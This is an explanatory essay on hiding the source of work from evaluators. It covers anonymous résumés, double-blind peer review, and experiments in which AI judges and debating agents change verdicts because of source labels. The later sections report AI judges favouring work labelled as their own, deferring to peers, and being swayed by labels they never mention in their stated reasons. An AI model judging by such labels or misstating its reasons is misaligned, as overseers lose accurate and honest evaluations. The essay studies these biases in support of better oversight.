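France passed a law in 2006 that required employers to remove names and addresses from job applications, but never enforced it. Instead, in 2009, the government let firms choose anonymous résumés when they hired through the public employment service, according to the research centre J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, turned the scheme into an experiment by randomly assigning participating firms to receive either anonymous or ordinary résumés. The experiment covered 598 job offers and 1,268 candidates, according to J-PAL's *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anomymes, en France*.

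In this study, minority candidates were people born abroad or to immigrant parents, and people living in deprived neighbourhoods. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* reports that their interview rate was 2.4 percentage points below that of other candidates with ordinary résumés and 13 points below with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points. The Connexion's *Anonymous CVs don't work* gives the same interview result as odds. A minority candidate's chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while other candidates' chances rose from one in eight to one in six.

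Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that firms chose whether to take part, and those that volunteered probably already discriminated less than most. The other is that recruiters judge the same weakness differently when they know the applicant's background. They may overlook mistakes in French if the applicant has a foreign name, or attribute weak qualifications to a deprived neighbourhood. Without the name and address, they can't make those allowances.

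As an invented example, suppose half of all applicants are strong, whatever their background. Among native French speakers, 10% of strong applicants and 40% of weak ones make mistakes in the French on their résumés. Among applicants who learned French later, the shares are 30% and 50%. By Bayes' rule, a recruiter who sees such mistakes and knows the applicant's background should put the chance that the applicant is strong at 20% for a native speaker and 37.5% for a later learner. If a quarter of applicants are later learners and anonymity keeps the recruiter from knowing which, the chance is 26% for anyone who makes such mistakes, which raises the estimate for native speakers and lowers it for later learners.

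The recruiter in this example uses the name to interpret the rest of the page and does not give it too much weight, so hiding it makes their reading worse. In the real experiment, some recruiters may instead have preferred minority candidates. Interview and hiring rates cannot distinguish these explanations because they do not show who would have done the job better.

Anonymity did reduce another bias. The Connexion reports that men became less inclined to recruit men, women to recruit women, and young people to recruit young people.

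In a trial in the Australian Public Service, more than 2,000 managers chose candidates from randomly assigned résumés, some of which concealed the applicant's sex. According to Sommers, quoted in Reason, the researchers expected concealment to help women, but it made managers less likely to shortlist them. Many senior managers were apparently already favouring women to make up for past exclusion.

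Other employers discriminate against minority applicants. Fang and O'Flaherty cite a Canadian study in which large employers were 20% less likely, and small ones 40% less likely, to seek interviews with applicants who had Asian-sounding names. Hiding names could well help these applicants. Newspapers also described a 2016 experiment in which removing identifying details raised women's interview offers from 5% to 54%, but Pallesen reports that the study does not exist.

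### When masking is cheap and when it is costly

Part of the difference between auditions and résumés is that an audition is a sample of the job, while a résumé is a report about work done elsewhere. A jury can judge the playing without seeing the musician, but a recruiter needs to know something about the applicant to interpret the résumé. Among AI outputs, a program that the evaluator can run is close to an audition. A summary of an experiment whose records the evaluator cannot open is closer to a résumé, and the evaluator may need to know which system wrote it and what that system had access to.

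Juries also have less need to know a violinist's background because everyone in a round plays the same excerpts, so no one has a harder task. Job applicants can reach the same line on a résumé by very different routes, and anonymizing the application hides the difference. An evaluator would miss a similar difference when comparing reports from two AI systems without knowing that only one had web access.

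Anyone who hides the source from evaluators also needs to know which way those evaluators lean. Evidence of discrimination elsewhere in the job market did not predict what the French volunteers would do. A small trial that shows the source label to some evaluators and not to others, on cases with known answers, would measure how they lean and whether that makes their judgments more accurate.

The harm from hiding information also depends on when evaluators can recover it. An orchestra can learn some of what the screen hid, because it sees its finalists and can hear the winner in rehearsal before making an offer. The French recruiters also met the people they invited, but by then 21 of every 22 minority applicants with anonymous résumés had missed the chance to explain themselves.

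## Double-blind peer review

In single-blind peer review, reviewers know who wrote a paper but remain anonymous to its authors. Double-blind review also hides the authors' names and institutions from the reviewers, which is a form of source masking.

Judging an AI system's argument is more like peer review than an orchestra audition. An audition jury hears the skill it is hiring for, while a reviewer reads a long text and usually cannot check whether its main claim is true. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a survey of 52 experiments in working review systems, Boudreau (2026) notes that reviewers judge how plausible, rigorous and coherent a study looks, without repeating it. He describes a 1998 trial at the British Medical Journal (BMJ) in which editors inserted eight errors into a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reports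 caught about two errors each on average, and 16% caught none.

Double-blind review might stop reviewers from favouring well-known authors and might help them choose better papers, but it could do one without the other. If well-known authors do write better papers, for example, a reviewer who relies on names may still choose well. Many experiments have tested whether names sway reviewers, and have generally found that they do. Few have measured whether reviewers who cannot see the names make better choices, and those few found little difference.

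### The advantage of a known name

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe an experiment they ran at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups of 121 and showed only one group the names and affiliations of the papers' authors. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group.

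Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend acceptance if an author was famous (odds ratio 1.63), came from a top-50 university (1.58), or worked at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook (2.10). For a paper that would otherwise have a 20% chance of a positive review, these ratios raise the chance to 29%, 28% and 34% respectively. The figures adjust for the quality of the paper, but quality was measured by the masked reviewers' scores, so the experiment cannot show whether masked reviewers judge papers better.

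Seeing authors' names also affected reviewers' bids for the papers they wanted to review. Reviewers who saw names bid for 19.9 papers on average, against 24.9 for those who did not, and favoured papers from top universities and companies. Some may have chosen a paper because they already admired the author's work, which would make their reviews kinder for reasons other than the name on the page. The experiment also ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it did not measure which papers were accepted. The conference moved fully to double-blind review in 2018, according to *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019).

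*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) kept reviewers from choosing papers by author name. It used one finance paper by two authors from the same institute: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. No draft was online. The journal's editor sent 3,299 invitations to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitations named neither author, and the manuscript showed one author's name or none.

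| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Nobody knows which of these rejection rates the paper deserved. A reviewer could reasonably expect more from Smith's paper before reading it, but reviewers who saw his name also gave higher ratings to the figures and tables and to how well the data supported the conclusions, which they could judge for themselves. That looks like a halo effect, in which a good general impression of someone raises the ratings of everything they do. However, the contrast in fame was extreme, and a test with one paper cannot show how large the effect usually is.

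Reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua judged the paper less harshly than those who accepted an anonymous invitation. The penalty for his name shrank and was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained. An author's name can therefore affect who agrees to review a paper as well as how they judge it.

The journal *Functional Ecology* randomly assigned 3,739 ordinary submissions from 2019 to 2022 to single-blind or double-blind review, and 1,432 of them went out to reviewers. Fox (2023) describes the trial, which he ran with Jennifer Meyer and Emilie Aimé, in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias*. Masked papers received lower ratings on average and fewer invitations to revise. *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2022) reports that first authors from richer or more English-proficient countries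 did much better than others when reviewers knew who they were, and about the same when reviewers did not. Authors from poorer countries did no worse when they were named, but where space is limited, the advantage to authors from richer countries still leaves fewer places for others.

The gap between men and women did not depend on masking. Fox advises journals against making anonymity optional, because the authors who gain most from being known are the least likely to choose it. In their reanalysis, *Editors Are Biased Too*, Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues (2024) found bias among the editors and argued for hiding authors' identities from them as well.

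*An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) studied grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. It used 400 real applications from Black scientists, 400 from White scientists matched on earlier scores and other features, and 400 from White scientists picked at random. Staff made a redacted version of each, without names, institutions or other identifying details. For each application, three new reviewers scored the original and three scored the redacted version, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9.

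Redaction worsened the matched White applicants' average score from 3.89 to 4.05 and barely changed the Black applicants' average, which went from 4.13 to 4.17. The gap between the groups fell by about half, from 0.20 to 0.10 standard deviations. The halving is plausible but uncertain, because the preregistered test of whether redaction affected the groups differently was not significant (p = 0.17), while a similar test with the randomly picked White applications was.

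Nakamura and colleagues could not determine why the scores fell. Reputation may have been inflating them, or redaction may have damaged applications that relied on the name, for instance where a leader in some technique had left out details that readers would trust them to know. The *Functional Ecology* trial mostly avoids this second problem because all submitting authors prepared anonymous manuscripts, and the journal then added the names to half of them. Names still helped authors from richer countries, and damage from redaction does not explain that effect. An AI developer who plans to mask outputs could copy this design by telling the system that the evaluator will not know which system wrote them.

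Newer conference trials also found that seeing authors' names affects scores, though not always for the same authors. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, randomly assigned 245 reviewers at a computational neuroscience conference to masked or unmasked review, and gave each of 657 submissions to two masked and two unmasked reviewers. Unmasked reviewers scored students' submissions about a quarter of a standard deviation below other people's. Masking shrank that gap by more than 60%, and the gap between the top 20 institutions and the rest by about 30%, though the second result was on the edge of statistical significance.

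*Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, published in August 2025, covers 530 abstracts at a conference on decision research. Boudreau reports that unmasked reviewers gave higher scores to abstracts with more senior coauthors and scored abstracts with Asian first authors about 0.17 standard deviations lower. The seniority effect largely disappeared under masking.

Earlier, in a trial of about 1,500 manuscripts at the American Economic Review, masking authors' names cut the acceptance rate from 14.1% to 10.6%. The rate fell little for authors from the top five departments and appeared to fall more for those from departments ranked 6 to 50, though the estimates for separate groups were imprecise. Boudreau concludes that the effect of names is well established but that the groups who benefit differ from trial to trial.

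### Whether masked reviewers choose better work

These trials show that reviewers defer to names, so *w* is above zero in the earlier formula for what masking gains, *w*(*a* − *s*). They do not show whether the text or the name is the better guide to quality. Testing that requires a measure of quality that does not come from the reviewers, and few trials have one.

The BMJ trial planted errors in a paper, and masked reviewers found no more of them than the others did. Masked reviewers also had about half the odds of recommending rejection, whereas masking made verdicts harsher at *Functional Ecology* and the *American Economic Review*. Spotting errors is only part of reviewing, and the BMJ trial used only one paper.

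A 1990 trial at the Journal of General Internal Medicine measured the quality of reviews rather than their verdicts. Editors who did not know which reviewers were masked graded the masked reviewers' reports at 3.5 out of 5 and the others at 3.1. Two other trials, published in 1998, found differences of about a tenth of a point, which the researchers considered too small to matter.

In the decision-research trial, neither group's scores predicted the quality of the talk, the size of the audience or the number of questions for the 108 abstracts accepted as talks. Both groups' scores predicted about equally well whether a submission would eventually be published. The conference's organising society later adopted anonymous review, according to Knowledgespeak.

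Uchida collected citations five years after the conference. Masked and unmasked scores predicted them equally well, and the papers that masked reviewers alone would have accepted were cited about as often as those that unmasked reviewers alone would have accepted. She could generally rule out a loss of more than five citations per paper from masking, but the average paper had about 26, so a modest loss remains possible. Citations may favour well-known authors for reasons other than quality, in which case this comparison would understate how well the masked reviewers did.

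Uchida's data also allow a direct test of whether reviewers who have a good text learn anything more from knowing its author's standing. Papers from the top 20 institutions averaged 33 citations, against 20 for the rest, so affiliation carried some information. But once she controlled for the masked reviewers' scores, accurate inference from affiliation explained essentially none of the extra credit that unmasked reviewers gave these papers. The masked reviewers had apparently got the same information from the submission itself, even though they saw only a two-page summary and a short description.

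She then ran a second experiment at the same conference, in which she asked reviewers to predict how each submission would fare. Much of the students' disadvantage came from reviewers' expectations about things other than the paper, especially the quality of the talk, and some came from mistaken beliefs about the paper. Neither explained the advantage of top institutions, which may reflect a preference for prestige itself.

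These reviewers were specialists judging work in their own field, so the result may not apply to overseers who know less than the AI systems they judge.

*Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) is more favourable to masking. It compares reviews of 5,027 papers from before and after the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference, adopted double-blind review in 2018. Scores for the most prestigious authors fell. Papers rejected under single-blind review also later earned more citations than those rejected under double-blind review, which suggests that masked reviewers were better at recognising weak papers. But the two groups of papers come from different years, so other changes in the field or the conference could be responsible.

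Disagreement between reviewers makes any gain from masking hard to detect. In the web search trial, two masked reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. Uchida estimated that replacing unmasked scores with masked ones would change 30% of the acceptances, but that about 25 of those 30 percentage points came from which reviewers a paper happened to get. An evaluation team with money for one improvement might do better to add reviewers than to mask them. Tomkins and colleagues estimated that using four masked reviewers instead of two would raise the reliability of the average score from about 0.5 to 0.63.

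A journal can reasonably adopt double-blind review on this evidence, because it makes treatment of authors fairer without clearly reducing quality. That argument is less useful to AI developers, who mask outputs mainly to get more accurate verdicts. The peer-review trials found roughly equal accuracy with and without blinding.

### How often reviewers guess the author

Reviewers often work out who wrote a masked paper. The published rates can't be compared directly, because some trials counted correct guesses and others counted suspicions.

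| Trial | What the rate counts | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal of General Internal Medicine | Masked reviewers who identified the authors | 27% | Boudreau |
| BMJ | Masked reviewers who named the authors in their reports | 26% | Boudreau |
| American Economic Review | Masked reviewers who guessed correctly | 46% | Boudreau |
| NIH grants | Redacted reviews that named the applicant or research group | 22% | Nakamura and colleagues |
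| *Functional Ecology* | Reviewers who said they knew or suspected the authors | About 60% | Fox |

In the *Functional Ecology* trial, 90% of the guesses were at least partly right, and more than half of the reviewers surveyed had some correct idea of the source. They mostly worked it out from the study's location, organism, methods and references, and few had seen a named version elsewhere. At the *American Economic Review*, guesses were particularly accurate for well-known authors, so masking worked least well for the people whose names were most likely to influence reviewers.

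More careful editing does not fully solve this. The NIH team spent four to twelve hours editing and checking each application, and reviewers could still name one applicant in five. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011, partly because early drafts were often online and reviewers needed the names to spot conflicts of interest. Software can also identify authors from their text.

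Masking still changed verdicts in these trials. When Nakamura and colleagues left out the reviews that had correctly identified the applicant, their results barely changed. In the BMJ trial, the effect on recommendations grew after the researchers removed the reviewers who had identified the authors despite the masking. Reviewers who think they know who the author is may also be unsure, and a suspicion probably influences them less than a printed name.

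### Word choice under anonymous review

Reviewers who don't know who the author is can still see how the author writes. Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019), in *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, studied research proposals submitted to the Gates Foundation from 2008 to 2017. The foundation's reviewers did not see the applicants' names, yet women's proposals received significantly lower scores. Neither the reviewers' characteristics nor the proposals' topics explained the gap.

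Much of the gap between men's and women's scores was associated with vocabulary. Men and women differed strongly in how often they used broad words, which suit many subjects, and narrow words, which are specific to a few. Reviewers gave higher scores to some kinds of wording, but that wording did not predict better research afterwards. Women whose proposals succeeded increased their scientific output more than successful men did.

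This study is observational. Proposals that differ in wording may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure, so the study cannot show that changing the words would have closed the gap. Its results are consistent with reviewers rewarding a style that carried little information about the quality of the work. Source masking cannot remove that kind of error because the style is part of the text.

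AI judges respond to phrasing too. An evaluator could prefer one system's outputs consistently without ever guessing which system wrote them.

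## Hiding which system or side produced an argument

Developers usually hide the source of an AI output by editing a prompt. They delete the words that tell an AI judge where each of two answers came from, or tell an AI agent which colleague made each argument. Researchers can repeat such an experiment thousands of times on the same text, which they could not do with human referees, so it is easy to measure how a source label changes an AI evaluator's judgments. Fewer studies try to measure how the label affects accuracy, because that is harder.

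*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It studies multi-agent debate, in which several AI agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and then decide by majority vote. There is no separate judge, so each agent is both an author and an evaluator, and labels distinguish its own earlier answer from a peer's.

### Telling deference from doubt

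Choi and colleagues ran five copies of the same model on each question and showed each copy its own previous answer together with one peer's. Among the cases where the two answers differed, they measured how often the copy adopted the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it repeated its own (obstinacy). The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a copy can also switch to a third answer.

On questions from a professional medicine test, a model called Qwen-32B adopted the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. This could be deference, but an agent that doubted its first answer would also have good reason to switch often, so the researchers built a model that separates the two explanations.

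In the model, an agent holds a positive number for every possible answer, and a larger number means a stronger belief. The numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Write α(*k*) for the number attached to answer *k*. The chance that the agent gives that answer is its share of the total:

P(answer *k*) = α(*k*) / sum of all the α's

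After reading the two answers, the agent adds a weight *w*(self) to the number for its own earlier answer and a weight *w*(peer) to the number for the peer's. An agent that cares only about content uses equal weights. One that defers to others gives the peer's answer more weight, and a stubborn one gives more to its own. If *T* is the total of all the numbers after this update, then

conformity = (α(peer) + *w*(peer)) / *T*

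obstinacy = (α(self) + *w*(self)) / *T*

Subtracting the second from the first splits the gap into two parts:

conformity − obstinacy = (α(peer) − α(self)) / *T* + (*w*(peer) − *w*(self)) / *T*

The first part is the belief difference, which is how much more the agent already believed the peer's answer than its own. The second part is the identity bias, which comes only from the labels.

In an invented example, an agent's numbers are 5 for answer A, 3 for B, and 1 each for C and D. It answers A and its peer answers B. It gives its own answer a weight of 1 and the peer's a weight of 4, so the numbers become 6, 7, 1 and 1, for a total of 15. It will now give the peer's answer 47% of the time and its own 40%, a gap of +0.07. The belief difference is (3 − 5)/15 = −0.13 and the identity bias is (4 − 1)/15 = +0.20. The agent believed more strongly in its own answer, and it now favours B only because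 B was labelled as another agent's answer.

Without labels, the agent cannot tell which answer should get which weight, so Choi and colleagues assume that it weights them equally. If it splits the same total weight of 5 evenly, the numbers become 7.5, 5.5, 1 and 1, and the gap is −0.13, which is the belief difference alone. They define the Identity Bias Coefficient (IBC) as the gap with labels minus the gap without them:

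IBC = gap with labels − gap without labels = (*w*(peer) − *w*(self)) / *T*

Here it is 0.07 − (−0.13) = 0.20. The coefficient is positive when the labels push the agent towards its peers and negative when they push it towards itself. The second equality is exact only if the agent gives the two answers the same combined weight with and without labels, as it does in this example.

The model also predicts that conformity and obstinacy should be about equal without labels when the agents are copies of one language model. The copies draw their answers from the same distribution, so on average an agent believes its own answer and its peer's equally.

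### What the masked prompt changed

The standard prompt puts the agent's earlier answer under the words "This was your most recent opinion" and then lists the opinions of "other agents". The masked prompt labels the two answers "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" and puts them in random order. The question, the text of both answers and the closing instructions stay the same. An agent might still recognise its own reasoning by its style.

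The new prompt removes both the labels and the fixed order of the answers. In the standard prompt the peer's answer always comes second, so an agent that favoured whatever it read last would also seem to favour its peers. A third prompt, with labels but a random order, would have separated the two effects.

Choi and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions: graduate-level science (GPQA), professional medicine, choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table shows the IBC after one round of debate.

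| Model | Science | Medicine | Continuations | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.080 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.087 | −0.015 | 0.100 | −0.145 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.539 | 0.220 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.262 | 0.584 | 0.311 | 0.092 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.079 |

The labels pushed agents towards their peers in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and question set. The effect was largest for Qwen-32B on medicine, where the gap between conformity and obstinacy fell from 0.608 with labels to 0.024 without them. Removing the labels did not always produce the predicted gap of zero. On medicine, Llama-8B went from leaning towards its peers by 0.151 to leaning towards itself by 0.157. Choi and colleagues report no margins of error, so the smallest coefficients may be noise.

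One of their transcripts shows that an agent can defer to its peer without giving a reason. Llama-8B was asked to explain persistent diarrhoea in a seven-month-old who drank cow's-milk formula, and correctly chose a temporary shortage of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer also blamed the milk sugar but answered with the letter for fructose intolerance. With labels, Llama-8B repeated its own correct reasoning, mentioned the other agent's view and then copied the wrong letter. Without labels, it compared the two opinions and kept the right answer.

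### Fewer reversals but the same accuracy

Deferring to a peer can lead an agent to abandon a correct answer or to correct a wrong one. With the labels masked, Qwen-32B abandoned correct answers 64.3% less often on medical questions and corrected wrong ones 14.9% less often. Most of the other pairings showed the same pattern. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that masking makes debate more trustworthy.

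Accuracy nevertheless stayed almost the same in the three models for which they compared it, and they offer a proof that it should. Suppose each agent currently gives the right answer 60% of the time. Its peers are copies with the same beliefs, so on average 60% of the weight it adds after reading the answers also goes to the right one, whichever agent supplied it. Its accuracy therefore stays at 60%. The labels change how the agent divides the added weight between its own answer and its peer's, but not how much goes to the right answer.

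The earlier formula for the gain from masking, *w*(*a* − *s*), gives the same result. A peer that is a copy of the agent is exactly as reliable as the agent, so *a* equals *s*, and deferring to the peer does no harm on average, however often it happens.

The proof treats each answer as a vote and ignores the quality of the arguments, although letting agents recognize the better argument is the main reason to hold a debate. The figures for Qwen-32B suggest that real agents sometimes do recognize it. Even then, the effect on accuracy may be small. Suppose, with invented rates, that the share of correct answers abandoned fell from 70% to 25% and the share of wrong answers corrected fell from 90% to 77%. If only one pair of agents in ten had one right answer and one wrong answer, accuracy would rise by about 1.6 percentage points.

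The proof also requires that all agents draw their answers from the same distribution. Most overseers work with systems of unequal ability, where the label may be informative. Choi and colleagues included a small test in which one agent played a doctor, but that agent had no real advantage in accuracy over the others.

All five models are small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of how large the bias is in the strongest current systems. In all five, the bias grew in a second round of debate, as agents built on answers that deference had already shaped. According to the main text, the bias can compound as the number of peers increases, but in the paper's test with Qwen-7B the coefficient was lower with four disagreeing peers than with one.

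### Tests with newer models

Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, adapted the coefficient to a working system that grades the rhetoric of political statements. Three AI advocates score each statement. If their scores differ enough, each advocate reads the others' scores and reasons, along with the names of the models that gave them, and may revise its own score. The advocates also see the name of a separate fact-checking model before they start. Dietrich filled the three advocate roles either with three copies of one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash) or with one of each.

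Hiding the names only in the revision round made almost no difference. On scales from −2 to +2, advocates moved towards their peers by 0.22 to 0.64 points on average, and the masking changed this by less than 0.02. Hiding the fact-checker's name as well showed that visible names increased the movement towards peers in teams made up of a single model and reduced it in the mixed team. Dietrich concludes that the effects of the two sets of names had cancelled out, so a developer who masks only one set and sees no change may wrongly decide there is no bias.

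The experiment used only 30 statements, and the results varied widely around each average, so the reversal needs to be replicated. Masking also hid less here than in Choi and colleagues' experiment. It removed only the names of the models behind the other scores, and each advocate could still identify its own.

*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) ran a smaller test in which one Claude 4 Sonnet agent proposed a way to clean a data table and another criticised it. Over 50 tasks, replacing the role names with neutral identifiers raised one measure of accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered another by 1.8, and neither change was statistically significant. The tone of the criticism did change. A critic told it was reading "the Generator's workflow" called it mostly sound and added minor suggestions, while a critic shown only the name "Agent A" objected that one step used a column that did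 not exist. If that difference is common, masking may help by making critics blunter as well as by making their objections be judged more fairly, but the evidence for blunter criticism is only these two examples.

When an AI system grades work instead of revising its own answer, the labels can have the opposite effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model picked 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 and wrote no prose, so that writing style couldn't affect the ratings. The same ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

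Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for differences in selection quality and for two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. Chae and colleagues then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and labelled each one either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the other label, whichever model had made the selection. All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label. Six of them both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

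They repeated the test on 90 full research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label again raised overall scores, by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale. It also raised novelty scores but lowered feasibility scores. So neutral rewriting does not remove the label's effect, and the label can help or hurt depending on what the judge assesses.

The difference from Choi and colleagues' result probably comes partly from the task. Their prompt asked an agent to update its answer after considering other agents' opinions, which encourages it to change its mind, whereas a grader gets no such encouragement. The models were also different. Correcting for the bias by adjusting scores would require a developer to know its direction in each case, while hiding the label works in either direction.

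### Labels that judges do not mention

An AI judge may also respond to source labels that don't refer to the judge itself. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six AI judges pairs of texts and asked which was better and why. The texts were 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from the LitBench benchmark. After each pair, the prompt stated a made-up source for each text, such as "a human author" or "a large language model". The researchers swapped the labels and measured how much more often the judge picked the first text when it carried the favoured label.

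Every judge preferred text labeled as human to text labeled as AI. On the stories, the swap moved the choice by 7 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 16 for GPT-4o, 25 for Claude 3 Haiku and 45 for Gemma-3-27B. On the explanations, it moved GPT-4o's choice by only 6 points. The judges mentioned these labels at most 2% of the time when they explained their verdicts. They wrote about clarity or completeness instead, so reading a judge's reasons is a poor way to tell whether a source label swayed it.

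Marioriyad and colleagues rank the preferences as expert, human, AI, then unknown. The top of this ranking is less well supported than the lower part, because they report the expert label only for GPT-4o on the explanations and did not compare it directly with the human label. Against an unknown source, the expert label moved the choice by 18 points and the human label by 7. With 100 pairs per test, a shift of 4 or 5 points is only a handful of verdicts.

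*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports the underlying rates. GPT-4o picked the first of two explanations 62% of the time when its label said "expert" and the other's said "unknown", and 44% of the time with the labels reversed. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the first of two stories 83% of the time when its label said "human" and the other's said "AI", and 61% with the labels reversed. Neither judge ever mentioned a label. Both papers use GPT-4o and the same two datasets, so neither independently confirms the other.

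Because "unknown" ranks low as a source label, a judge may also treat a line such as "Source: withheld" in a masked prompt as a bad sign. The risk is greatest when some outputs carry a name and others do not. It is safer to leave out any mention of the source for every output.

Judges also react to a writer's stated nationality. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics and then rate their agreement with each one. Every model rated every statement under ten conditions, including no source, "a person", a person from a named country, and a named AI model, for 192,000 ratings in all. Without a source, average agreement was above 90% for almost every pairing of writer model and judge model.

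Agreement fell when the author was labelled as being from China, most of all for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. Its ratings dropped by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. On international politics, Grok 2 dropped by 14.2 points and OpenAI's o3-mini by 2.6. In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, but that expectation has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

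The models in these experiments are now old. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in late October 2026 with a much weaker cue, the filename. Popov asked them to rate the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10 and changed only the filename, for instance from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". He repeated each combination 152 times. Filenames that named an AI lowered the average score by 0.09 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, and raised it by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

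These averages hide larger effects that differ between documents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a sample exam answer 0.75 points more when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival, but gave a book extract 0.56 points less. Changing the label moved the book extract's score by up to 0.85 points, almost half the gap between the model's average scores for the best and worst documents. In a second study, which used 90 AI-written texts, all three judges scored files with human names 0.11 to 0.13 points higher than files with AI names. The effect again depended on the document, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 less than a fifth of the variation due to labels came from a preference that held across documents.

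Popov could not pass real filenames through the service he used, so he put them in the text of the prompt. A side test suggested that uploading files gives different results. If the bias changes from one document to the next, deleting the filename will fix an individual score, but subtracting an average penalty will not.

Most of these experiments show that labels change verdicts, but not that the verdicts get worse, because stories, opinions and prose quality have no answer key. Brown and colleagues give better evidence that a label can reduce accuracy, because a false expert note they gave to AI judges overturned verdicts that had been right. For the other labels, the case for masking depends on the label being false or irrelevant by design.

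### Readers who took little notice

Experiments on people have often found much smaller effects. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. A third of the readers were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, a third that a human policy expert did, and a third were told nothing about the author.

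The messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Readers who saw the AI label moved 1.0 point less than those who saw the human label and 0.1 points more than those who saw no label. Neither difference was statistically significant. Older readers, however, moved about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one. The labels did not change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Among readers shown a label, 95% believed the AI label and 89% believed the human one.

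Gallegos and colleagues designed the study to detect a difference of 3 points. Their results are consistent with the AI label reducing persuasion by up to 2.9 points compared with the human label, or 30% of the whole effect. When they excluded readers who had not believed the label, the difference grew to 1.8 points and came close to significance. So the study rules out a large penalty for AI authorship but not a moderate one.

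*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and Alonso, 2025) found a similar result in conversations. In the study, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with an AI that argued against it using facts and evidence. Some participants were told they were talking to an AI tool, and others that they were talking to a human expert. The study also varied whether the AI used a human-like tone. Confidence in the beliefs fell significantly, with no significant difference between the conditions. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the messages themselves reduced belief, whether or not people thought an AI had written them.

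Other studies had different results. A survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, especially if the human was an expert. In another, readers liked vaccine messages less when they thought an AI had written them instead of a health authority. In a third, readers who knew that advice came from an AI considered its source less competent, but were as willing as other readers to use it.

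### Why the findings differ

Part of the contrast between people and AI judges comes from differences in sample size. The table compares four results by dividing each shift by the width of its rating scale. The comparison is rough because the measures differ.

| Study | Evaluators | Labels compared | Shift as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Ten AI judges | "Your own" and "another language model" | 7% |
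| Germani and Spitale | DeepSeek Reasoner | "A person from China" and no source | 6% |
| Popov | Three AI judges | Human and AI names, on AI-written texts | 1.1% to 1.3% |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 people | Human expert and expert AI | 1.0%, not significant |

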